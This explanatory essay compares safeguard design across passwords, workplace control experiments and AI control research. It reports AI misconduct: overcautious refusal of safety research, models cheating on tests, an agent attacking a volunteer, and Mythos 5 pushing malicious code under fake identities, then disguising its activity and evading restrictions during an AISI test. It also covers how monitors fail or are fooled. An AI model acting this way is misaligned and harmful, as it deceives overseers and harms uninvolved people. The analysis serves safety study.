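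In those sessions the prompts protect nobody, however well they might work on a user who read them. Anthropic points out that a sandbox isolating the agent's tools was already available and safer, but that users have to configure it for each new capability. Like the hospital's air gap, the stronger barrier takes more work to use. A safeguard that looks weaker can protect people better if they leave it on. Gusto adopted the classifier partly because prompts were making its engineers more likely to skip permission checks entirely.

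Anthropic also guarded against the old workarounds. While the classifier is running, Claude Code suspends the broadest standing rules, because they would let commands bypass it, and restores them if the user changes mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is more realistic if they don't have to review anything else.

### Passwords that expire

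For decades, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months. A change should lock out an attacker who has stolen the old password, but it doesn't help if he does all his damage on the first day, or if nobody has stolen the password.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested how well password expiration works against the attacker it is meant to stop. The University of North Carolina required a new password every three months, with at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character. The university gave the researchers 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, without the account names. They cracked about 31,000 of the passwords. For 7,752 accounts, these included at least one password that the user had later replaced.

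They then wrote a program that guesses a later password by making small edits to an old one, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2" or moving the digits to the front. The program learned from some accounts which edits worked best, and the researchers tested it on others.

When the attacker could make unlimited guesses on his own computer, as he could with a stolen encrypted file, the program found the later password for 41 percent of accounts, in less than 3 seconds on average for each one it broke. The success rate rose to 63 percent among users who had made this kind of edit before. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses is harder to beat, but the program still broke into 13 percent of accounts within five guesses and 18 percent within ten.

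The 41 percent figure is probably somewhat high for the university as a whole, because the sample excluded accounts whose passwords weren't cracked. If none of the excluded accounts had a guessable later password, the figure for all 10,374 accounts would be about 31 percent. But the program tried only a limited set of edits, so a more thorough attacker might succeed more often.

Stronger passwords were not consistently harder to break. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by estimated password strength, the program broke 54 percent of the weakest fifth, 22 percent of the next fifth, and 40 to 44 percent of each of the three strongest fifths. They suggest that people who have worked hard to invent one good password don't want to invent another three months later. If that is right, strict rules about what a password must contain may undermine the rule about changing it, although Zhang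 and colleagues say this needs more testing.

Zhang and colleagues advise against rejecting any new password that looks too much like an old one. Their program combines hundreds of edits, so a user would struggle to understand why the system had refused a password, which would add to the frustration that caused the workaround. They also mention a user who wanted to keep a favourite password on a system that stored only the last few. He changed his password repeatedly until the favourite dropped off the list.

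The study had no comparison group whose passwords never expired, so it can't show that expiry made passwords weaker. It does show that expiry gave much less protection than its designers expected. They had analysed what an attacker might do but assumed that users would choose a completely new password each time. That assumption was wrong, so expiry failed one of the conditions for coverage, which is that the safeguard works as its designers modelled it.

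Official advice changed in 2017, when the US standards agency, NIST, told organisations not to require regular password changes. It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and then change them in predictable ways, such as increasing a number. The current rules, in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, prohibit requiring regular changes. Organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that somebody has compromised a password. This still protects users who are attacked and spares most others a forced change, but it depends on somebody noticing the theft.

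The rules also reverse the two practices that Yudkowsky's Coral complained about. They forbid requiring a mix of character types and recommend letting people see what they type. They require length instead, with a minimum of 15 characters where the password is the only protection.

NIST has also dealt with approval fatigue. Some login systems sent a request to the user's phone and asked them to compare two codes and approve the login. Attackers who had the password could keep sending requests until the user approved one to make the requests stop. NIST no longer accepts this method and requires the user to transfer a code from one device to the other. A tired user can't do that by reflex, but the extra step makes every legitimate login slightly slower.

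### Hume's maxim and Bowles's reply

A rule can also do harm by showing people that somebody distrusts them. Political theorists have long recommended designing institutions for the worst kind of citizen. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume gives the maxim that a constitution's designer should suppose every man to be "a knave" who pursues only his private interest, and should make it serve that interest to cooperate. Otherwise, Hume argues, people's liberty depends on the goodwill of their rulers, which is no security at all. He didn't believe that everyone was a knave, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact.

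Like Shlegeris's cryptographer, Hume offers a design for the worst case that should also work in easier ones. But his argument has to assume that the rules don't reduce goodwill too much. Suppose a citizen's contribution to the public good is the sum of what the rules make worthwhile and what the citizen does out of goodwill. A rule that increases the first part makes knaves contribute more, but it makes honest people contribute more only if it reduces the second part by a smaller amount.

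The economist Samuel Bowles argues that appeals to self-interest often weaken people's willingness to act for the common good. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) reviews experiments in which this happened. *The economics of nice folks* (2008), a news report on his article, describes six day-care centres where lateness doubled after they started fining parents who picked up their children late. A likely explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine turned extra time into something they could buy.

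A parent who cared only about money would have been late less often once lateness cost something, so the fine passes Hume's test. It failed because many of the parents didn't care only about money. A much larger fine might have worked on everyone, but it would have been harsh on a parent stuck in traffic.

Bowles also argues that rules written for amoral citizens can, over time, make people more amoral than they would have been under other rules, according to *Is it Time to Rethink the Idea of the Amoral Economic Man?*, UCTV's report on a talk he gave at Berkeley. If so, selfish behavior under a strict rule doesn't show that the rule was needed.

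### The hidden costs of control

An experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), isolates the effect of distrust. One player, the agent, has 120 units of money and decides how many to give to another, the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal may impose a minimum, which is 10 units in the medium-control version.

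The minimum can only help with a selfish agent, who gives 10 units instead of nothing. But many agents responded by giving less than they would have given freely. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

Whether the principal should impose the minimum depends on how many agents are selfish and how strongly the willing ones react. Suppose willing agents give 30 units freely but 20 under control. The minimum is then profitable only if more than half of agents are selfish. If willing agents instead give only 2 units less under control, it is profitable when more than one agent in six is selfish. Later experiments have mostly found a smaller reaction.

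Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with the 10-unit minimum. They too found hidden costs, but subtitled their paper "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, then ran four repetitions of the low and medium versions with 476 students. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. The entry *The Hidden Costs of Control* in FORRT's catalogue of replications records the outcome as mixed.

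Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also found a possible reason for the disagreement. They asked their students how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces, and the answers resembled those in the original study. When they then ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee, the hidden costs did significantly outweigh the benefits of control. People may resent control about as much as Falk and Kosfeld thought, but act on it less when their own earnings depend on the choice.

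This supports Hume more than Bowles, at least in this game. A minimum designed for selfish agents usually didn't backfire with ordinary ones, although the principal gained less from it than a calculation assuming selfish agents would predict. Strangers play the game for only a few minutes, so it can't test Bowles's claim about how people change over years.

### Training text about hostile AI

An AI model might also come to fit a pessimistic assumption about AI by learning from text that portrays AI that way. Language models are trained on text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and safety research about scheming ones. If most of the AIs in that text behave badly, a model that learns to play the part of an AI may behave badly too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

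Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced a difficult choice. The AIs chose wrongly in the texts for one model and rightly in the texts for the other.

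The models then answered 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

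| What the model read about AI | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that pessimistic text about AI does harm is limited. Adding it raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 percentage points in the situations it described and not at all in others. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the score of 51 percent looks more like random choice than a consistent preference for misaligned actions. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile text, so the improvement may not come from removing the hostile text alone.

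Optimistic text had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. So it seems that a model can be shown what could go wrong and still behave well, if the AI in the story chooses well. Models trained on the extra documents scored slightly lower on seven tests of general ability, by 2 to 4 points on average.

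Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, the kind that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on optimistic documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. But when the researchers added the documents about misbehaving AI only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

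The models were small and well behind the leading ones. They answered each question by choosing between two options, and had no tools or long tasks in which to act on their choices. Each version was trained only once, because repeating the training would have cost too much, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller effects.

Work on larger models gives the idea more support. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat for reward and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the researchers also trained a model on documents that separated this kind of cheating from bad character, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The misbehaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on what the model had learned to associate with cheating. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent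 a similar spread of bad behaviour with their optimistic documents, but failed.

According to the same summary, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries that the problem could get far worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman, because writing about superhuman AI is especially negative. If he is right, writing about hostile superintelligence could make weaker systems less safe, although nobody has yet tested this on a superhuman model.

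The comparison with Falk and Kosfeld's agents is loose. Those people reacted to another person's decision to control them, while the models absorbed patterns from text and could have done so without feeling distrusted. None of these studies restricted or monitored a model and then measured whether it became less cooperative. A Faraday cage that a model never learns about can't influence it through training text. If the text is the problem, developers can add documents about well-behaved AI without removing the cage.

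## How present AI systems fail, and whether safeguards against scheming help

Researchers in AI control design monitors, restrictions and checks that should stop a model from causing a disaster even if it is scheming. Most known failures of present models have other causes, so developers who install these safeguards need to know whether the safeguards also help with those failures.

A schemer can take any action that the same model could take by mistake, so a lock that keeps every model from deleting a company's backups protects against both scheming and mistakes. A safeguard is less certain to protect against mistakes if it depends on what a schemer would choose to do. For example, designers may assume that a schemer will rarely misbehave because it wants to avoid getting caught, and employ only enough reviewers for rare incidents. A confused model could cause more incidents than those reviewers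 can handle.

Control researchers also concentrate on extreme harms, such as an AI escaping from its developer or sabotaging research. A model could stay within every limit they set and still often produce plausible but wrong work, which is the harm that users care about.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI errors look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

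error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10, three models might compare like this:

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 100% |
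| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". A model that reliably pursued a wrong goal would score close to zero, because it would go wrong in the same way every time.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

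On every task, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. The questions may still explain some of this, because a long argument can make more of the answer choices look reasonable than a short one.

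The results on model size were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell slightly with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

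Developers can reduce inconsistent errors by averaging E answers, which divides the variance by E but doesn't change the bias. With 32 answers, the third model in the table would have a variance of 0.125 instead of 4, but its bias² would still be 4. Majority voting in a flight computer likewise can't correct a bug that every channel shares. Averaging also doesn't work for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, though a developer could ask several copies of a model for a plan and act only if they agree.

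Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the model wasn't trained to have. Their tasks had clear targets, though, and they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. Those errors would be reward hacking, which doesn't require a model to scheme.

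### What the measure leaves out

RobertM criticized the study in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). By the study's measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, and a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost totally incoherent. Yet such a model would make hardly any errors, and RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't coherently pursue a goal against people's interests.

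RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because in most of its experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. The smallest models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is poor evidence about the goals a capable model would have.

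In a reply, one of the study's researchers accepted part of this criticism. The researcher conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, since the study measured only whether errors repeat across separate runs, not whether the errors within one run fit together. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and consistency as "inconsistent" and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding.

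Whether a model is inconsistent across separate runs or disorganised within a single run matters for safeguards. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share p of its runs, and each run is scored 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is p, so bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p), and variance makes up a share 1 − p of the error. If a model plans and carries out a theft in one run out of a hundred, 99 percent of its error counts as incoherence, however well it organises the theft. The study can therefore help a developer decide whether to ask a model the same question twice, but not predict how well organised a rare failure will be.

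### Barak's bounded misalignment

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes his impression that current models' misalignment is "bounded". A model may follow the letter of its instructions and miss the point, or pursue its task so single-mindedly that it ignores limits any user would expect. He thinks it generally doesn't pretend to work on the task while pursuing an unrelated goal.

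If that is right, developers can choose better monitors. A developer who suspects that strong models are scheming can't rely on one to watch another, because the two might collude. A weaker model may be easier to trust, but it may not understand what it is watching. Barak argues that under bounded misalignment, a model with one task and a monitor with another won't both abandon their instructions for a shared goal. The monitor can then be as strong as the model it watches, or stronger if the developer gives it more computing time. Adding monitors also helps, which it wouldn't if they all colluded.

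Suppose a weak monitor catches 70 percent of all violations, while a strong one catches 95 percent of ordinary violations but none of those in which it colludes. If the strong monitor would collude in 10 of every 1,000 violations, the weak monitor misses about 300, including 3 of those 10. The strong monitor misses only about 60, including all 10. The strong monitor is better unless a collusive violation does more than about 35 times as much harm as an ordinary one. People who expect collusion to end in a takeover would put the ratio far higher, and would choose the weak monitor even if they thought collusion very unlikely.

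Using both monitors would avoid this choice. If they miss ordinary violations independently, together they would miss about 15 of those and 3 collusive ones. The developer would have to pay for more computing and handle false alarms from both.

Barak doesn't rule out that scheming will emerge as models become more capable. Some people suspect that it already has and that models hide it well. In response, he recommends several kinds of monitoring throughout training, so that developers have a chance to catch scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it. He also thinks that bounded misalignment could do enormous harm in high-stakes work, including developing the next generation of AI. If each generation passes on slightly more misalignment than it received, the problem will grow even if no model has a secret plan.

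### The AISI incident of July 2026

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the best-documented example of how far a model may go to finish a task. It describes a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing Internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

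In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

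According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. By the calculation above, 79 percent of its error was incoherent. But in the worst run, it researched its targets, created false identities and adapted when people grew suspicious. Someone who expected inconsistent failures to look like industrial accidents would not have prepared for this behavior.

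Barak's description fits the incident better. AISI concluded that the agent took these actions to complete its task, and found no separate goal. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed that instruction. A clear instruction and a solvable task are ordinary remedies that would have removed some of the causes, though nobody would rely on them against a schemer. They wouldn't have removed every cause, since Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

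Mythos 5 behaved like an adversary towards anyone in its way. It tried to get malicious code past a reviewer and used an anonymity network to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. An AI can therefore search for ways to defeat a safeguard without having any goal of its own to hide. For this reason, safeguards that people had developed against human attackers were useful. The maintainer didn't take a stranger's code on trust, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people staying alert.

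One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left. This may count against Barak's claim about collusion, but the agents all had the same task, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. A monitor whose task is to catch violations would have no such reason, and AISI didn't test whether one would cooperate with them.

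### Would another model have objected?

AISI then replayed the attack in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

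With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 samples out of 25, but 12 percent is still much too high a rate for attacks on a stranger. Such an instruction is a weak safeguard by the standards of AI control, but it had by far the largest effect of anything added.

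At 16 pieces of evidence, the errors were perfectly consistent, so Hägele and colleagues' measure would give zero incoherence instead of 79 percent. The replay began late in the worst run, after the model had chosen its approach. How random a failure looks evidently depends on where in the run the experimenter starts measuring.

Mythos 5 had often concluded from bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning". All the models they questioned produced some invalid arguments, but Mythos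 5 produced the most.

These results partly support Barak's proposal. When the evidence was good, Mythos 5 could recognise the attack as harmful while a copy of it carried the attack out. A second copy assigned to check the first might well have objected, and a developer who refused to use strong models as monitors would have gone without that check. But with the evidence as it stood in the real incident, Mythos 5 usually failed to say that the attack was harmful and out of scope. The second copy would probably have made the same mistake, even without colluding with the first.

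A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may also be misled by the justifications in it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made it seem justified. A monitor that checked only whether the agent was sending code to strangers under false names would not have considered those justifications. It would also catch a schemer, so this kind of check transfers well. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

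### How far the incident generalises

AISI chose unusual test conditions and saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But other models have behaved similarly to Mythos 5. In the replays, six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

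The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether awareness of testing or improved training explains the better behaviour of newer models. Control researchers already discount good behaviour in tests because a schemer would deliberately behave well in them. Developers of ordinary systems may need the same caution, since a model that merely tries to do what testers seem to want will also look safer than it is.

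At least one related case has occurred outside a test. Anthropic's research on agents from summer 2026 describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. Less dramatic rule-breaking is common. In July 2026, AISI found that every model in its hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less. AISI thinks training methods matter more than capability alone.

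Severe cases seem rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation with no Internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone outside, so the search can't be used to estimate how often severe cases occur when agents do have that opportunity.

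A model could also fail without breaking any rule. Suppose it can't find a file it needs, finishes the task anyway and doesn't mention the problem. The user may then rely on the result without knowing that the file was missing. This omission would fit bounded misalignment because it concerns the assigned task, but a monitor that looks for forbidden actions could easily miss it.

### Wentworth's case against control research

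John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that if AI developers come to rely on models for safety research, plausible but faulty work could be more dangerous than an attack. He expects the first AIs that can transform research to have roughly human ability, and thinks most of the danger comes from the much stronger systems that follow. On this view, the first AIs need to help work out how to align a superintelligence, because it isn't enough that they don't kill people themselves.

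In the scenario he considers most typical, a company asks such an AI for a solution and gets "slop", which looks fine at first glance but doesn't work. The researchers can't easily check it, because the only full test would be to build a superintelligence. Or the AI may flatter them by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, its arguments may convince them despite containing a fatal gap. They may establish that the AI isn't scheming and feel reassured, although an honest AI can also be wrong. The company then builds the superintelligence and loses control of it.

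Wentworth estimates that scheming by these early AIs makes up a small part of the total risk, so research that deals only with scheming can't reduce the total by much. Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations but a very unconvincing argument for giving it less than, say, 20 percent of safety research. Stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research seemed to him "quite robustly good". He added that control would deal with some failures that don't involve scheming and would probably reduce the risk from moderately superintelligent models.

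Eight months later, Wentworth replied that Shlegeris had not really argued against his main point. He also admitted that he hadn't argued for his own view that scheming by early AIs is either unlikely or comparatively easy to fix. They had identified where they disagreed but didn't pursue it further.

Even if Wentworth is right about the proportions, they don't determine how to divide research effort. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, with 4 points from scheming and 16 from slop. Halving the risk from scheming would lower the total by 2 points, the same as reducing the risk from slop by an eighth. If nobody knows how to make progress on slop, control could still be the better use of research effort. Shlegeris considers control tractable, but neither he nor Wentworth estimates how much progress a given amount of work would produce.

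Shlegeris includes getting useful research from a scheming AI in AI control, but excludes getting it from an AI that isn't scheming. He suggests studying the two problems separately because the right techniques differ somewhat. In 2021 he had written that solutions developed under pessimistic assumptions would generalise to easier situations, but an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone is an easier situation that needs some methods of its own.

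A monitor for sabotage can miss sincere mistakes because it may look for hidden intentions or suspicious actions, and a sincere mistake involves neither. A reviewer who checks whether a proof is valid will reject a bad one regardless of who wrote it or why. Comparing several attempts may also help if the errors vary between runs, as Hägele and colleagues found they do on long tasks. It may not help against flattery, because every copy of the model could flatter the researchers in the same way.

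Recent tests have found more unhelpfulness than sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research. This somewhat supports Wentworth's view of where the everyday problems lie. It can't show that future models won't scheme, and the models tested are now about a year old.

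### Small incidents as warnings

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that control might increase the risk of catastrophe. He expects AI accidents of every size, from trivial to fatal, and thinks control is likely to prevent the small and medium ones but may not stop the largest. The public would then see few failures before a very large one. Kulveit points out that aviation became safe partly because crashes forced governments to act on dangers that people in the industry already knew about. Evidence that stays inside an AI company may have much less effect, and he doubts a company would shut down a model just because it caught the model misbehaving.

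Defenders of control reply that companies that don't look for misbehaviour will usually find less of it. An AI that sabotaged research or planted hidden flaws in later models would cause no visible damage, so without monitoring there would be no warning. They also expect a capable schemer to avoid obvious harm until it has a good chance of winning. If so, few useful accidents would happen in public anyway, and preventing them loses little. Kulveit answers that seeking power in secret is much harder than seeking it openly, and that even quite clever AIs will make mistakes.

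His argument is stronger for ordinary systems than for schemers. A confused model doesn't wait for the right moment or conceal its errors, so its small failures are a fair guide to its large ones. A safeguard that silently corrected the small failures could hide a fault from developers until the safeguard itself failed. But developers can avoid most of this harm by recording and publishing what the safeguard stops, as airlines do with near misses.

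The AISI incident shows that a failed attack can still serve as a warning. The maintainer blocked the code, and AISI published an account within about a week of discovering what had happened, told the people affected, and began to tighten its tests. Kulveit could fairly object that disclosure is part of AISI's job as a public body, and that a company might have kept quiet. He could add that the attack attracted attention because it reached real people, and that AISI's new limits on Internet access should prevent future attacks from doing so.

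Simulated tests can replace some of the lost warnings. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulation more often than the company's earlier models. The public learned of the problem without anyone being put at risk. But governments may respond less strongly to a simulated attack than to a real one, and Kulveit's argument depends on that difference.

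## Policies built for superintelligence if AI stays controllable

Kulveit feared that governments would see too few accidents and do too little about AI. They might also do a great deal about the wrong danger. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that drastic policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be controllable. They expect it to be controllable, and compare it to electricity and the Internet, which changed society enormously but gradually.

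Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls, licences to build powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. They accept that such limits might help contain a superintelligence, because governments can watch a few developers more easily than thousands. But they object that the same limits create new harms if AI is an ordinary technology.

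### How a limit on access can backfire

If only a few companies are allowed to build the best models, they gain market power, and only their own researchers have the deep access that some safety research needs. Many applications then depend on the same few models, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in all the applications that use it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

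The limit may also fail if somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. Defenders who had relied on the limit would then face attackers with powerful AI before patching their software or starting to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers who want central control may give an AI more access to private data. A chatbot might read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. That creates a new target for thieves and gives the AI access that people who fear superintelligence would rather withhold. They argue from mechanisms and historical analogies, so they show how a limit could backfire but not how badly.

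Proponents of open release concede that although it spreads power and gives defenders better tools, it could also make a superintelligence harder to contain. A simple calculation shows why the same policy can be right in one case and wrong in the other. Suppose each model independently has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year.

| | One model for everyone | Ten models, each with a tenth of users |
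|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that every user is affected at once | 1% | Practically zero |
| Average share of users affected | 1% | 1% |

Having ten models is safer than having one if society can cope when a tenth of users are affected, but it is nearly ten times as dangerous if one failure could mean a superintelligence that nobody can stop. Real developers use similar data and methods, so their models would share some flaws, which would make the difference between one model and ten smaller in both cases.

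The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes part of this in its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more quickly in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Concentration can make it easier to respond to an attack, even if it exposes more people to the same flaw.

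The group also says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It prefers rules on what companies may do, and treaties under which countries slow down together. This answers the charge of concentrating power well, because a limit on how powerful anyone's AI may become doesn't reserve the best AI for a few. But the limit would need to be enforced, and inspectors with very intrusive powers could themselves become a danger.

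### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, which is a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They sort the measures that would increase it into four groups. The last two columns of the table compare how useful each would be in the two futures.

| Group | Examples | If AI stays controllable | If a superintelligence resists control |
|---|---|---|---|
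| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Helps | Helps beforehand, but probably not afterwards |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Helps | Helps |
| Preparing for AI's dangers | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Helps | Mostly helps |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Helps | May make things worse |

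Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. Their opponents at the AI Futures Project support much of the list, including transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and describe the pair as "maybe 75% allies". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs.

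Encouraging defenders to use AI is less certain to help. The AI Futures Project warns that if the defenders' AI and the attackers' AI are both misaligned, the two might strike a deal. Barak's bounded misalignment would make such a deal unlikely, but it might not hold for a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously, while being ready to change course if AI develops differently. Changing course would be fairly easy with competition policy, but not with open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or monitor its users, and other people can remove the safeguards. A government that changed its mind could therefore stop only future releases.

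### Extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in a Knight First Amendment Institute reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulations that would stop companies from selling some products. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. An emergency order banning all open-weight models as a precaution would do all three. They don't rule such measures out, but they ask for a stronger justification as more of these features apply.

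They also doubt that strict limits on AI would work. Nuclear nonproliferation was very costly but somewhat enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and its core techniques are widely known. A government determined to keep powerful AI scarce might therefore have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish.

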